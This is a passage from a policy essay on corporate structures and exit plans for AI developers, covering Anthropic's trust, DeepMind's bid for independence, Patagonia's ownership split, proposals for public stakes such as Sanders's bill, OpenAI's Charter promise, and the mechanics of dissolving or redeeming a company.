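By October 2026, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah was the only original trustee left. The other trustees then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was empty. These trustees have less obvious ties to the founders than the first group did, and Bernanke's reputation doesn't depend on Anthropic's approval. But none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance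 body but not an AI safety body.

The trustees' one-year terms may also be a weakness. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter draws on research into companies owned by foundations. These companies tend to do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners", and trustees who might leave next year are less likely to develop that attitude. Short terms make it easier to replace a trustee who neglects the job, but the remaining trustees make that decision, and they may be neglecting the job too. Terms of four or five years would give trustees time to learn the business, and staggering the terms would keep them from all ending at once.

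Anthropic's trust has chosen directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Neither the trust nor the directors it chose are publicly known to have stopped Anthropic from doing something the founders wanted. They may have had no reason to, or they may have settled disagreements in private. Either way, the trust has less of a public record than OpenAI's safety committee, whose chair testified about two formal requests to delay a release.

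After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. His answer was good news for investors, but a trust that can't cause such a crisis may also be unable to remove a chief executive who should be removed.

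### What investors object to

In his *Los Angeles Times* column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Michael Hiltzik complains that public shareholders have no voice in running the company, so they must have faith in its seven founders. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests in the "short, medium or long-term". The warning about the long term is the important part, because founders often ask shareholders to take lower profits now for higher profits later, whereas Anthropic's shareholders have agreed that the higher profits might never come.

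The objection also concerns conduct. Shareholders sometimes press a company to behave better, so a structure that protects founders from greedy shareholders also protects careless founders from legitimate complaints. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also controls his company through shares with extra votes. Activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times.

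Anthropic can answer that, unlike Meta, it has a trust, which is a fair reply as long as the trustees are willing to hear such complaints and act on them. Anthropic could strengthen this answer by letting a group of Class A shareholders formally raise a safety concern with the trustees, who would have to publish a response.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that the company's legal duty to balance interests could lead some investors to discount the stock. We can't tell from the listing price whether they did, because nobody knows what investors would have paid if Anthropic were an ordinary corporation. A 5% discount that left a company valued at $1.5 trillion would have cost shareholders about $79 billion.

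Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that are somewhat reassuring for investors. Since 1980, newly listed technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes because investors are eager to buy, so the votes may be a result of the companies' strength rather than a cause of it. Ritter's companies were also mostly run for profit, so his figures don't show whether investors do well when founders and trustees are free to give up profit.

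### Is the trust an exit plan?

The trust was an exit plan for control, because Anthropic committed in advance to shift power over the board when a stated event occurred. But the event was not tied to extreme success. The $6 billion threshold is about 4% of what Anthropic had raised by the time it listed, and a date would have had the same effect. The later transfer, in which the founders lose their special share, depends on their leaving.

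The trust also doesn't limit anyone's returns. If Anthropic became worth $15 trillion, its shareholders would keep the full value of their shares, apart from any dilution by the company's public benefit fund. The trust's directors would still have to consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding whether to release a dangerous model, whereas OpenAI Group's directors must ignore those interests in safety and security decisions.

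The trust could become part of a fuller plan without a new legal form. For example, the charter could provide that once Anthropic earned $120 billion in a year, or an outside panel found that it had built AGI, the trust alone would fill the seventh seat and the directors would put the mission first in safety decisions. Anthropic would have to persuade its stockholders to accept the change, which would have been easier before the listing.

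### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, tried to gain independence for their London AI laboratory after selling it to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Google had agreed to their request for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology, but it never disclosed the board's members.

DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they did not think a single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. They also wanted to keep their work out of weapons and surveillance. At a staff retreat in 2017, DeepMind's leaders spoke of turning it into a "global interest company", a business that would serve the whole world. No country's law provides for such a company, so lawyers would have had to build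 it out of existing legal forms.

One candidate was a company limited by guarantee, a British form that many charities and clubs use. It has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises a small sum, often £1, toward the company's debts if it closes. The members elect the directors, but they own nothing they could sell at a profit, and the company's rules usually forbid dividends.

A company without shareholders can't raise money by selling shares. Under the reported plan, Google's parent company, Alphabet, would have kept funding DeepMind in exchange for an exclusive license to its technology, with ethical limits on how Alphabet used it. DeepMind would have gained some control over its inventions, but most of the profit would still have gone to Alphabet. For example, if Alphabet had paid DeepMind's costs of $2 billion a year and earned $50 billion a year from DeepMind's models, Alphabet's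 shareholders would have received the $48 billion difference, even though DeepMind had no shareholders. Removing shareholders therefore ends a company's profit-seeking only if the company also keeps outsiders from taking the profit through a contract.

Independence on these terms would also have been fragile, because Alphabet would have been DeepMind's only large source of money and its main customer, much as Microsoft was for OpenAI in 2023. Alphabet could have influenced DeepMind almost as easily as before unless DeepMind had both a funding contract for ten or fifteen years and members whom Alphabet had no part in choosing.

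In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that DeepMind would remain part of Google. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019, and its accounts for that year show that Alphabet had waived a debt of £1.1 billion. Having spent so much, Alphabet had little reason to give up control of research that was becoming more valuable every year. Two years after the talks ended, Google merged DeepMind with its own AI team, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

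Google's position deserves some sympathy, because it had bought the whole company, covered its losses for years and borne the risk that the research would lead nowhere. If the founders wanted independence, they should have insisted on it in 2014, while they could still refuse to sell, because after the sale they could only ask for it. They could have sought a right to separate on a fixed date, or a special share held by outside trustees, like Anthropic's Class T, though Google might then have paid less or walked away.

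### Patagonia's split between votes and money

In September 2022, Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, and his family gave away the company, which was worth about $3 billion. They put all the voting shares, 2% of the stock, into the Patagonia Purpose Trust, which exists to protect the company's values and independence. The other 98%, which has no voting rights, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends money on protecting nature and fighting climate change.

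Chouinard had considered selling Patagonia and donating the proceeds, but a new owner might have abandoned the company's values or dismissed its staff. He also rejected a stock-market listing because he thought shareholders would press for short-term profit. The transfer took effect at once instead of depending on a future trigger, so the family could not change its mind later if the promise became expensive.

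Patagonia sends the Holdfast Collective whatever it doesn't reinvest, which the company expected to be about $100 million a year. Early in 2024, The New York Times reported that groups linked to the nonprofit had distributed about $71 million. The amount the Holdfast Collective receives depends on how much Patagonia's directors choose to reinvest. If Patagonia makes $100 million and they reinvest $60 million, an equal dividend on every share gives the Holdfast Collective $39.2 million. If they reinvest everything, it gets nothing and can't vote against the decision.

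In return, the arrangement avoids the temptation to gamble that OpenAI's nonprofit faced when it both controlled the business and owned the profits left after investors were paid. At Patagonia, the trust that elects the directors has only 2% of the stock, and the nonprofit that receives the money can't tell the directors to take more risk. An AI company could copy this separation and add a protection for the recipient, such as a minimum payout once profits pass a stated level.

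Critics of the transfer note that the family and its advisers still guide the trust, and that the family avoided the large tax bill a sale would have brought. The family did pay about $17.5 million in tax on the gift to the trust, and it received no deduction for the much larger gift to the Holdfast Collective, because the nonprofit is allowed to take part in politics. For an exit plan, the complaint about influence is more important, because a trust run by the founder's relatives may protect the founder's wishes well but is a poor check on the founder.

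Patagonia was also far easier to give away than an AI developer would be. It makes a steady profit, doesn't need to raise billions of dollars for computers, and had no outside shareholders to persuade. Anthropic's founders own about a tenth of their company. To copy Patagonia in full, they would need the consent of the other shareholders, whose shares were worth about $1.35 trillion at the listing price.

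## Transferring ownership or control to the public

Anthropic's founders would need the other shareholders' consent to transfer the whole company, but a government could transfer an AI company without it by taxing shareholders in stock or forcing them to sell.

Public ownership can take four forms. A public fund can hold shares that earn money but bring little influence. A government can hold a special share, often called a golden share, that earns no money but lets it veto certain decisions. A government can also buy the whole company, or several countries can own a developer together through an international body.

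In the United States a company can agree to any of these by contract, and Congress can impose them by statute. The president can't seize a company without authority from Congress, as the Supreme Court ruled after Harry Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike. The Constitution also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and courts usually set it at market value.

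### Shares that bring money but little control

The best-known recent American precedent is Intel, the chipmaker. In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for almost 10% of the company's stock, with no seat on the board. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), $5.7 billion of this came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from a defense program. Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026) gives a figure of $11.1 billion, which includes $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received.

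Intel therefore gave up the shares mostly for money the government had already awarded it. Days earlier, President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A company's agreement to a contract is only loosely voluntary when the other party can do it so much harm.

The count of 41 companies comes from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes these deals. Its *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 22 of the deals as only announced, 15 as closed and four as partly closed. Cato also argues in *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt* that the CHIPS Act gives officials no express authority to take stock. A drafter who wants a public stake to survive a change of president should get a statute first.

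In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including those who own no shares. According to the proposal, as quoted by Thubron, officials and AI companies would decide together how to provide the initial funding, and the fund could invest in both AI developers and the many other firms that use AI. Investing in both is useful because competition may pass the gains from AI to developers' customers, and a fund that owned only AI developers would miss those gains. But OpenAI did not commit to contributing any particular amount.

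In June, Trump told reporters about ideas under which "the American public essentially becomes a partner" in AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan* reported that industry figures had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. Altman reportedly considered offering 5% of OpenAI and suggested that other leading developers give the same share, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026). Trump's officials disagreed about what to do with any shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a national fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into investment accounts for children, according to a Semafor report cited by Fortune (2026).

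A 5% stake would not bring each person much money. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, was worth about $1.95 trillion in November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, counting all options and similar claims, and OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion. A 5% stake in all three would be worth about $248 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, each American would receive about $36 a year.

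Even a passive stake changes the government's incentives, because the government also regulates the company. If officials ordered a pause that cut Anthropic's value by 10%, or $175 billion, a public fund with a 5% stake would lose $8.75 billion, about $26 per American. A fund that owned half the company would lose $87.5 billion, about $257 per American. Voters who had come to rely on a yearly payment from the fund might oppose the pause for the same reason shareholders would.

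### Senator Sanders's plan for a 50% stake

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have votes in large AI companies as well as money from them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that these companies built their models from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should own a share of the result. The same argument applies to people in other countries, who also created this material, but only Americans would receive the proceeds under his plan.

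Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales, including makers of AI chips, data-center operators and robotics firms. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of all its shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. At Anthropic's first closing price, the public's half of Anthropic would be worth $875 billion.

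The company would have to issue the new shares proportionally in every class of stock. If read literally, this requirement would give the Treasury a second Class T share in Anthropic and half the votes for the three directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust now elects alone. The Treasury would also get half of the special shares that the OpenAI Foundation uses to appoint OpenAI's board. The bill could therefore weaken two existing attempts to put someone other than investors in charge, whether or not Sanders intended that.

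Half the votes is just short of a majority, so the fund could block a proposal but could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. But many shareholders don't vote. If the holders of a fifth of the other shares didn't vote, the fund would win with 50% of all votes to 40%, even if the remaining shareholders all opposed it.

A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, but a party that held the White House and both chambers would still control every appointment. The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members of the Federal Trade Commission had the same protection,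 but Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025.

The fund's representatives could put public safety, workers' welfare and several other goals ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it. But the commission could not use its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete. That rule protects customers from price-fixing, but it might also stop the commission from making all the leading developers slow down together, which is the most valuable thing an owner of half of each company could do for safety.

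### What the Sanders plan would pay and what it would cost

Sanders estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion of stock and could pay out 5% a year, or a little over $1,000 per American. Under the bill, however, no payment may require the fund to sell shares. According to Roll Call, Sanders said the money would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. To cover its part, Anthropic would have to pay about $44 billion a year to the fund and the same amount to its other shareholders. The total of $87.5 billion is more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The early payments would therefore have to be much smaller, unless the commission chose to sell some of the stock, along with its votes.

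Sanders told AP, "We're not going to lose any money, even if there is a bust" (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026). He is right that the Treasury would pay nothing for the shares. But if the fund lost value, the yearly payments would fall and Congress would face pressure to make up the difference.

The tax would apply again whenever a company issued shares, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $1 trillion, and the company raises another $100 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $1.1 trillion, so the fund's half rises to $550 billion. The new investors need shares worth the $100 billion they paid, which leaves the earlier private owners with $450 billion, down from $500 billion. The earlier owners lose half of whatever the company raises. Companies would borrow more to avoid this, and a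 startup would have good reason to keep its sales just under $200 million.

Companies with other businesses would also have 90 days to separate their AI operations completely. Alphabet would have to split off Google DeepMind, and SpaceX would have to split off xAI. Critics told The Center Square that the plan would send AI companies abroad. The bill would still treat a company as American if it moved its headquarters but kept the same owners, unless it did substantial business in its new country. It could do little about researchers who resigned and joined a new company overseas.

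The plan's cost could depend on whether the Constitution requires the government to compensate shareholders. Sanders's bill describes the levy as an excise tax on AI activity, presumably because the Constitution makes a federal tax on property almost unworkable. Shareholders would argue that the government was taking half their company without compensation. They could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the government had to pay raisin growers for crops it made them hand over. The government could answer that it was collecting a tax from the company in newly issued stock and not taking anyone's existing shares. If the shareholders won, the government would owe $875 billion for its half of Anthropic alone.

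The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave it "virtually no chance" of passing. Democrats then made large gains in the November midterms, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). But the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump could veto a new version until January 2029.

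### A share that carries only a veto

The British government made golden shares well known in the 1980s, when it sold state companies but wanted to stop foreign buyers from taking over the sensitive ones. The main recent American example is U.S. Steel. In June 2025 its Japanese buyer, Nippon Steel, gave the federal government a golden share in return for permission to complete the purchase. The company needs the government's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shift production or jobs abroad, or cut promised investment. While Trump is president, the company's charter gives these consent rights to him or someone he chooses.

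A golden share costs the government almost nothing, even if the company is worth trillions, because the company keeps its profits. Shareholders may still lose money if the veto deters a bidder or keeps an unprofitable plant open. The administration reportedly invoked its rights over U.S. Steel within three months. The company had planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, and reversed the decision.

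The rescue of those jobs, though many people would welcome it, shows how easily officials can use a national-security power for local politics. A golden share in an AI developer would need to cover a short, precise list of decisions, such as a sale of the company, a transfer of its most advanced models abroad, or the release of a model that had failed an agreed test. Congress could give the veto to a regulator with technical staff rather than to the president, and require the regulator to publish its reasons each time it used the veto.

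A company can also issue the share early and have its powers begin only when a set trigger is met. Officials would then have no reason to interfere while the company was small, and the company could not refuse to issue the share once it was powerful. But the share gives its holder only a veto, which can stop a dangerous release but can't make the company do safety research or share its profits.

| Measure | What the government gets | Status in late 2026 |
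|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | Almost 10% of the stock, no board seat | Agreed in August 2025 |
| U.S. Steel golden share | Vetoes, no share of profits | In force since June 2025 |
| Stakes in leading AI developers | Perhaps 1% to 5% of the stock | Discussed, but no deal publicly known |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not settled | Company proposal |
| Sanders's bill | Half the stock, with its votes | Introduced but not enacted |
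| Section 1051 of the Senate's defense bill | Power to buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries | Not enacted when Cato wrote about it |

### What it would cost to buy a whole company

Anthropic is the easiest leading developer to price, because its shares now trade every day. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts its value after the first day of trading at $1.27 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.75 trillion including all the stock that employees and others had a right to receive. The higher figure is the better guide for a buyer, though somewhat too high because some of those people would have to pay for their shares.

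If the government borrowed $1.75 trillion at 4% to buy Anthropic, it would pay $70 billion a year in interest. The company's operating income, at the second-quarter rate, is less than $4 billion a year. The government would get the company's cash, but it would also take on nearly $900 billion in commitments, mostly for computing. Buying OpenAI and SpaceX too would bring the total price to about $4.95 trillion, close to a year of federal revenue, and would still leave out Google DeepMind.

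In a voluntary purchase, shareholders usually want a premium over the market price, perhaps 30%. In a compulsory purchase, they are entitled only to market value, but they can dispute the valuation in court. Officials could not count on lowering the price by threatening to nationalize the company, because American courts generally disregard changes in value that the government's own project caused.

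Fixing the price in advance would change these sums greatly. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, according to UA.News' *Сінгапурський фонд GIC має намір зберегти інвестиції в ШІ-компанію Anthropic*. Suppose the company had then given the government an option, a right to buy it later on agreed terms.

| How the price is set | Price in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Market value | $1.75 trillion |
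| Market value plus 30% | $2.28 trillion |
| The September 2025 valuation, unchanged | $183 billion |
| The same valuation plus money invested since, all growing at 20% a year | $439 billion |
| 25 times yearly operating income, roughly as in Britain's 1844 railway law | $97 billion |

A government buyout price fixed at $183 billion would have ended Anthropic's fundraising. Investors put in $30 billion in February 2026, $65 billion in May and $107 billion at the listing. They would not have put $202 billion into a company that the government could buy for less. The railway formula is just as unsuitable for a business that is growing quickly and spends nearly all it earns, because it would set a price below the cash Anthropic already holds.

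The price of $439 billion takes new investment into account and gives investors a reasonable return. It is a quarter of the market value, but the apparent saving of $1.3 trillion overstates what the government would gain. If investors had expected the government to use the option, they would not have paid much more than the option price for shares, and Anthropic would have had to sell nearly half of the company to raise the same $202 billion.

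A trigger would reduce this problem less than one might expect. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of being worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance of being worth $833 billion, so it is worth $1.75 trillion on average. If the government has the option to buy it for $1 trillion, but only in the first case, the average value for shareholders falls to $850 billion. They lose about half their value to an event with a 10% chance, because the trigger fires when the company is most valuable. A company could grant such an option cheaply soon after its founding, but a developer already worth over $1 trillion would need something very large in return.

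After the purchase, the government would have to choose who runs the company. It could create a federal agency or a public corporation, or it could own the models and hire a contractor to operate them, much as it owned the Hanford site and hired DuPont to run it. It could not force the researchers to stay under any of these arrangements.

### Ownership by many countries

An American agency would answer to American voters at best, although AGI would affect everyone. In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research organization Forethought, proposed Intelsat as a model for an international AGI project. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar consider it a better guide than the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI's main uses would be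 commercial.

Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, represented the United States and managed Intelsat's satellite system. It began with 61% of the votes, enough to block any decision, but major decisions also needed the support of members holding another 12.5%. By 1969 Intelsat's satellites covered the world. The American share fell as more countries joined, and later rules tied each member's ownership to its use of the system.

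The United States could join a similar AI body through a treaty, which requires approval by two-thirds of the Senate, or through an agreement that Congress authorized by ordinary law. The body would need a developer, so the government would first have to persuade or force a company to sell. If members split the price of Anthropic in the same proportions as Intelsat's original votes, the United States would pay $1.07 trillion and the other members would pay a combined $683 billion. Intelsat's founders avoided this expense because they were starting a new system instead of buying an existing one.

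Joint ownership would give other countries income and some influence, and so less reason to race the United States or steal its technology. But a larger group would find it harder to keep secrets and make decisions quickly. Some countries would also stay out, as the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival satellite organization. In 2001 Intelsat's members turned it into a private company, which is the reverse of what an exit plan is meant to do.

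Bostrom's alternative is for AGI companies to have shareholders all over the world. Countries would not have to negotiate a new institution first, which matters if AGI is only a few years away. Foreign governments that owned shares would gain from the company's success, so they would have less reason to sabotage it.

Singapore's government investment fund, GIC, is a good example in Bostrom's favor. It put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three rounds, and its stake was worth about $15 billion at the listing price, according to UA.News, or roughly $2,500 for each person living in Singapore. Sanders's plan would take half of Anthropic for Americans, worth about $2,200 per person at the same price, so Singapore already has slightly more per person from buying early.

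But Singapore is rich, and most countries have no comparable fund. GIC also bought in private rounds that were closed to the public. Ordinary investors could not buy shares until Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, and even then orders reached about six times the number of shares for sale, according to The National. Shares give foreigners little influence over Anthropic because its founders and trust control the votes. Bostrom's model is therefore much better at spreading money among people who already have some than at giving everyone a say.

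### Public accountability and state power

The best argument for public control is that voters can replace a government but not Anthropic's founders or OpenAI's directors. Sanders's commission would also have to publish its votes in each company every quarter, and no leading developer's controlling owners promise anything similar. This might not make the commission accountable, though, because voters choose a president for many reasons and few would change their vote over a decision at one AI company.

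State control also carries a danger that private control doesn't. A government already has the police, the army and the power to tax, but it needs many people's cooperation to use them. If AI could do those people's work, a government that controlled the best systems would need that cooperation much less. Early in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A company whose directors answered to the president would have found it much harder to refuse. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has also warned that Sanders's idea could hasten the merging of corporate and government interests, according to ARY News' *Trump administration explores taking an equity stake in OpenAI* (2026).

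A government can still influence a company in which it owns no shares, because officials can use contracts, export licenses and investigations to put pressure on it. In November 2026, according to CBS News, the White House helped to bring Jensen Huang back as chief executive of Nvidia, although the government owned no stake. A statute that set out the government's rights and required it to disclose when it used them could even make its influence easier to see.

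Ownership gives the government a new reason to favor one company over another. Cato quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, who asks who would win a contract if the Pentagon owned stock in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. Equal stakes in all the leading developers, as Altman reportedly suggested, would remove the reason to favor one of them but would give the government a financial interest in protecting the whole group from newcomers. Norway's national fund, which Sanders cites as a model, owns no more than 10% of any listed company.

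### Taxing profits without taking control

A tax can raise as much money as a public stake without transferring any voting rights. Suppose a company earns $600 billion, all of it taxable in the United States at the corporate rate of 21%. It pays $126 billion in tax and has $474 billion left. If a public fund owned half the company and the company paid out everything left, the fund would receive $237 billion, and the public would get $363 billion in all. A tax of 60.5% would raise the same amount.

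Taxing a developer and holding its shares in a public fund have different results when the company reinvests its earnings. A developer that spends everything on computers and research may owe little tax for years, while a public fund would gain from the developer's rising share price. But a tax raises cash directly, while a fund must wait for dividends or sell shares. A government can also adjust a tax each year and apply it to every company, including firms that use AI profitably without developing it. Norway combined taxation and public ownership: much of its fund's original money came from heavy taxes on oil profits and the state's direct ownership of oil fields, and the fund then invested abroad.

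Some politicians and AI executives already favor taxes. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a levy on AI firms to support displaced workers, according to TAG24. Dario Amodei wrote in June that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, as Roll Call reports. The US government also takes a share of the proceeds from some AI chip sales to China under a January 2026 export rule, though it owns none of Nvidia's stock.

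Congress could enact a tax now that applied only to extreme profits, using brackets like those of the windfall clause. It would bind every developer subject to American tax law, including those that would never sign a voluntary promise. Shareholders would have more warning than under a sudden transfer of stock, and the tax would cost them nothing unless their company made extreme profits. Its main weakness is that it would leave the same people in charge of the technology. The revenue could fund compensation for lost jobs, but the tax could not stop a dangerous release.

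## Stopping work or dissolving the company

An exit plan can require the developer to stop its own work on AGI, either by joining a rival's project or by closing down, whereas a tax on extreme profits would let that work continue. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised to join a rival's project under certain conditions.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. So it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to start assisting that project instead. Two careful developers would then work on one project, with more staff and computers and less reason to rush.

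The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It gives only one example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In a close race, this condition could easily go unmet. Suppose three careful rivals each have an independent 30% chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 66%, but no single rival passes 50%, so OpenAI could go on competing with all three. The promise also applies only if the other project gets close before OpenAI does, and a developer can usually find reasons to think it is ahead.

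OpenAI never said who would judge whether a rival was value-aligned, though its nonprofit's board presumably would have. It also didn't say whether a company with investors or military customers could qualify. "Assisting" is just as vague, and might mean sharing safety research, lending staff, or handing over computers and model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI could lawfully stop on its own, but an agreement between two competitors that one of them will leave the market can break American antitrust law.

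The Charter isn't a contract, because OpenAI made the promise to no one in particular. Investors had agreed in writing to put the mission first, which would have helped OpenAI if it had stepped aside and one of them had sued. But that agreement gave no rival or member of the public a right to demand that OpenAI step aside. In 2023, OpenAI still cited the promise, along with the return cap, as a part of its structure that gave it good incentives. OpenAI is not publicly known to have invoked the promise.

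In April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles that leave out its promise to step aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could lead to a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up its own project. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

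OpenAI has not announced that it withdrew the Charter, and the full text was still on its website in June. But OpenAI (2026) said that month that the five new principles guide its work. So at the end of 2026, the Charter's promise is probably still formally in place but has little influence on the company's plans. Altman promised to be open about why OpenAI's principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving this promise out of the new list.

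One respectable reason he could have given is that putting OpenAI's resources behind the leading project would further concentrate power over AI. He now argues that this power should be spread widely instead of resting with a few companies.

### How a company closes

A company that stops work can resume it later, but dissolution is much harder to reverse. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so dissolving either one would require approval from a majority of its whole board, then from the holders of a majority of its voting stock. The company would then file a certificate with the state. It would normally continue to exist for three years to settle its affairs, but it couldn't carry on its old business.

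Anthropic's founders could probably block a dissolution with their special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could not force one, even if all four directors it helps to choose supported it. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors but owns only about a quarter of the stock, so it would probably need other shareholders' support for a dissolution. Directors don't need a shareholder vote to stop training a model, and OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. A plan that has to work quickly should therefore rely on those powers and leave dissolution for later.

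A company that dissolves must put its creditors before its shareholders. It must pay its known debts or set money aside for them, and provide for pending lawsuits and claims likely to arise within ten years. For an AI developer, those might include claims for harm caused by models it has already released. If the company pays its shareholders too early, creditors may be able to recover the money from them.

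Suppose OpenAI Group sold everything for $150 billion and owed $60 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake, would receive $23.4 billion of the remaining $90 billion and would have to use it for charity. If the Foundation closed too, its assets would have to go to another charitable use, supervised by the courts and state attorneys general. The other shareholders could spend their $66.6 billion however they liked, because a public benefit corporation may distribute what remains after its debts to its owners.

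Model weights are the hardest asset to deal with. Directors who delete them before creditors are paid could face lawsuits, because the weights may be the company's most valuable asset. Selling them to the highest bidder could put a dangerous model back into use. A plan should therefore specify whether the company will delete the weights or give them to a named custodian, and reserve enough cash that nobody needs to sell them. It must also cover copies and licenses held by others. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models runs through 2032, and dissolving OpenAI might not end it.

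Large American employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Customers also need time to move their work elsewhere, and some will have contracts for services the company can no longer provide. Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracts with customers in June 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

### Buying out the shareholders instead

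A company can also redeem its shares by buying them back at a price set in advance. The shareholders then lose their claim on future profits, but the work continues. After a dissolution, the work ends and the shareholders divide whatever is left.

The company's charter has to give it the right to redeem the shares, or shareholders can refuse to sell. Delaware law also forbids a redemption that would impair the company's capital, a rule that protects creditors. If the total price, *P*, and the cash the company can spend each year, *F*, stay constant, redemption takes *P/F* years.

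Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 ran at $7.8 billion a year, by Mowshowitz's count. If the company spent all of that on redemption at its listing value of about $1.5 trillion, it would need 192 years. Buying only the shares already issued, worth about $1.1 trillion, would take 141 years.

The other cases below are hypothetical, and all start from a price of $1.5 trillion.

| Cash spent on redemption | Price of the remaining shares | Time needed |
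|---|---|---|
| $7.8 billion every year | Fixed | 192 years |
| $7.8 billion, growing 20% a year | Fixed | About 20 years |
| $7.8 billion, growing 50% a year | Fixed | About 11 years |
| $100 billion every year | Fixed | 15 years |
| $100 billion every year | Rising 5% a year | About 28 years |
| $100 billion every year | Rising 10% a year | Never |

Shareholders who have to wait years for their money will want the price to rise in the meantime. At 10% a year, it would rise by $150 billion in the first year, more than the company would pay out. Anthropic's cash flow isn't certain to grow either, since The Tech Portal reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter.

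Redemption also gives the company an incentive to earn as much as it can as soon as it can, which is bad if the plan is meant to make it cautious. A company that stops work also loses the revenue it needs to buy out its shareholders. Redemption therefore suits a plan to end private profit from a business that keeps running, but is little use for shutting one down.

### Contracts that run until 2045

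AI developers often agree to pay for computers years before they use them. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing showed $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases. An amendment a week later put the total for leases and purchases at $895.4 billion. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might owe under arrangements without fixed sums, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

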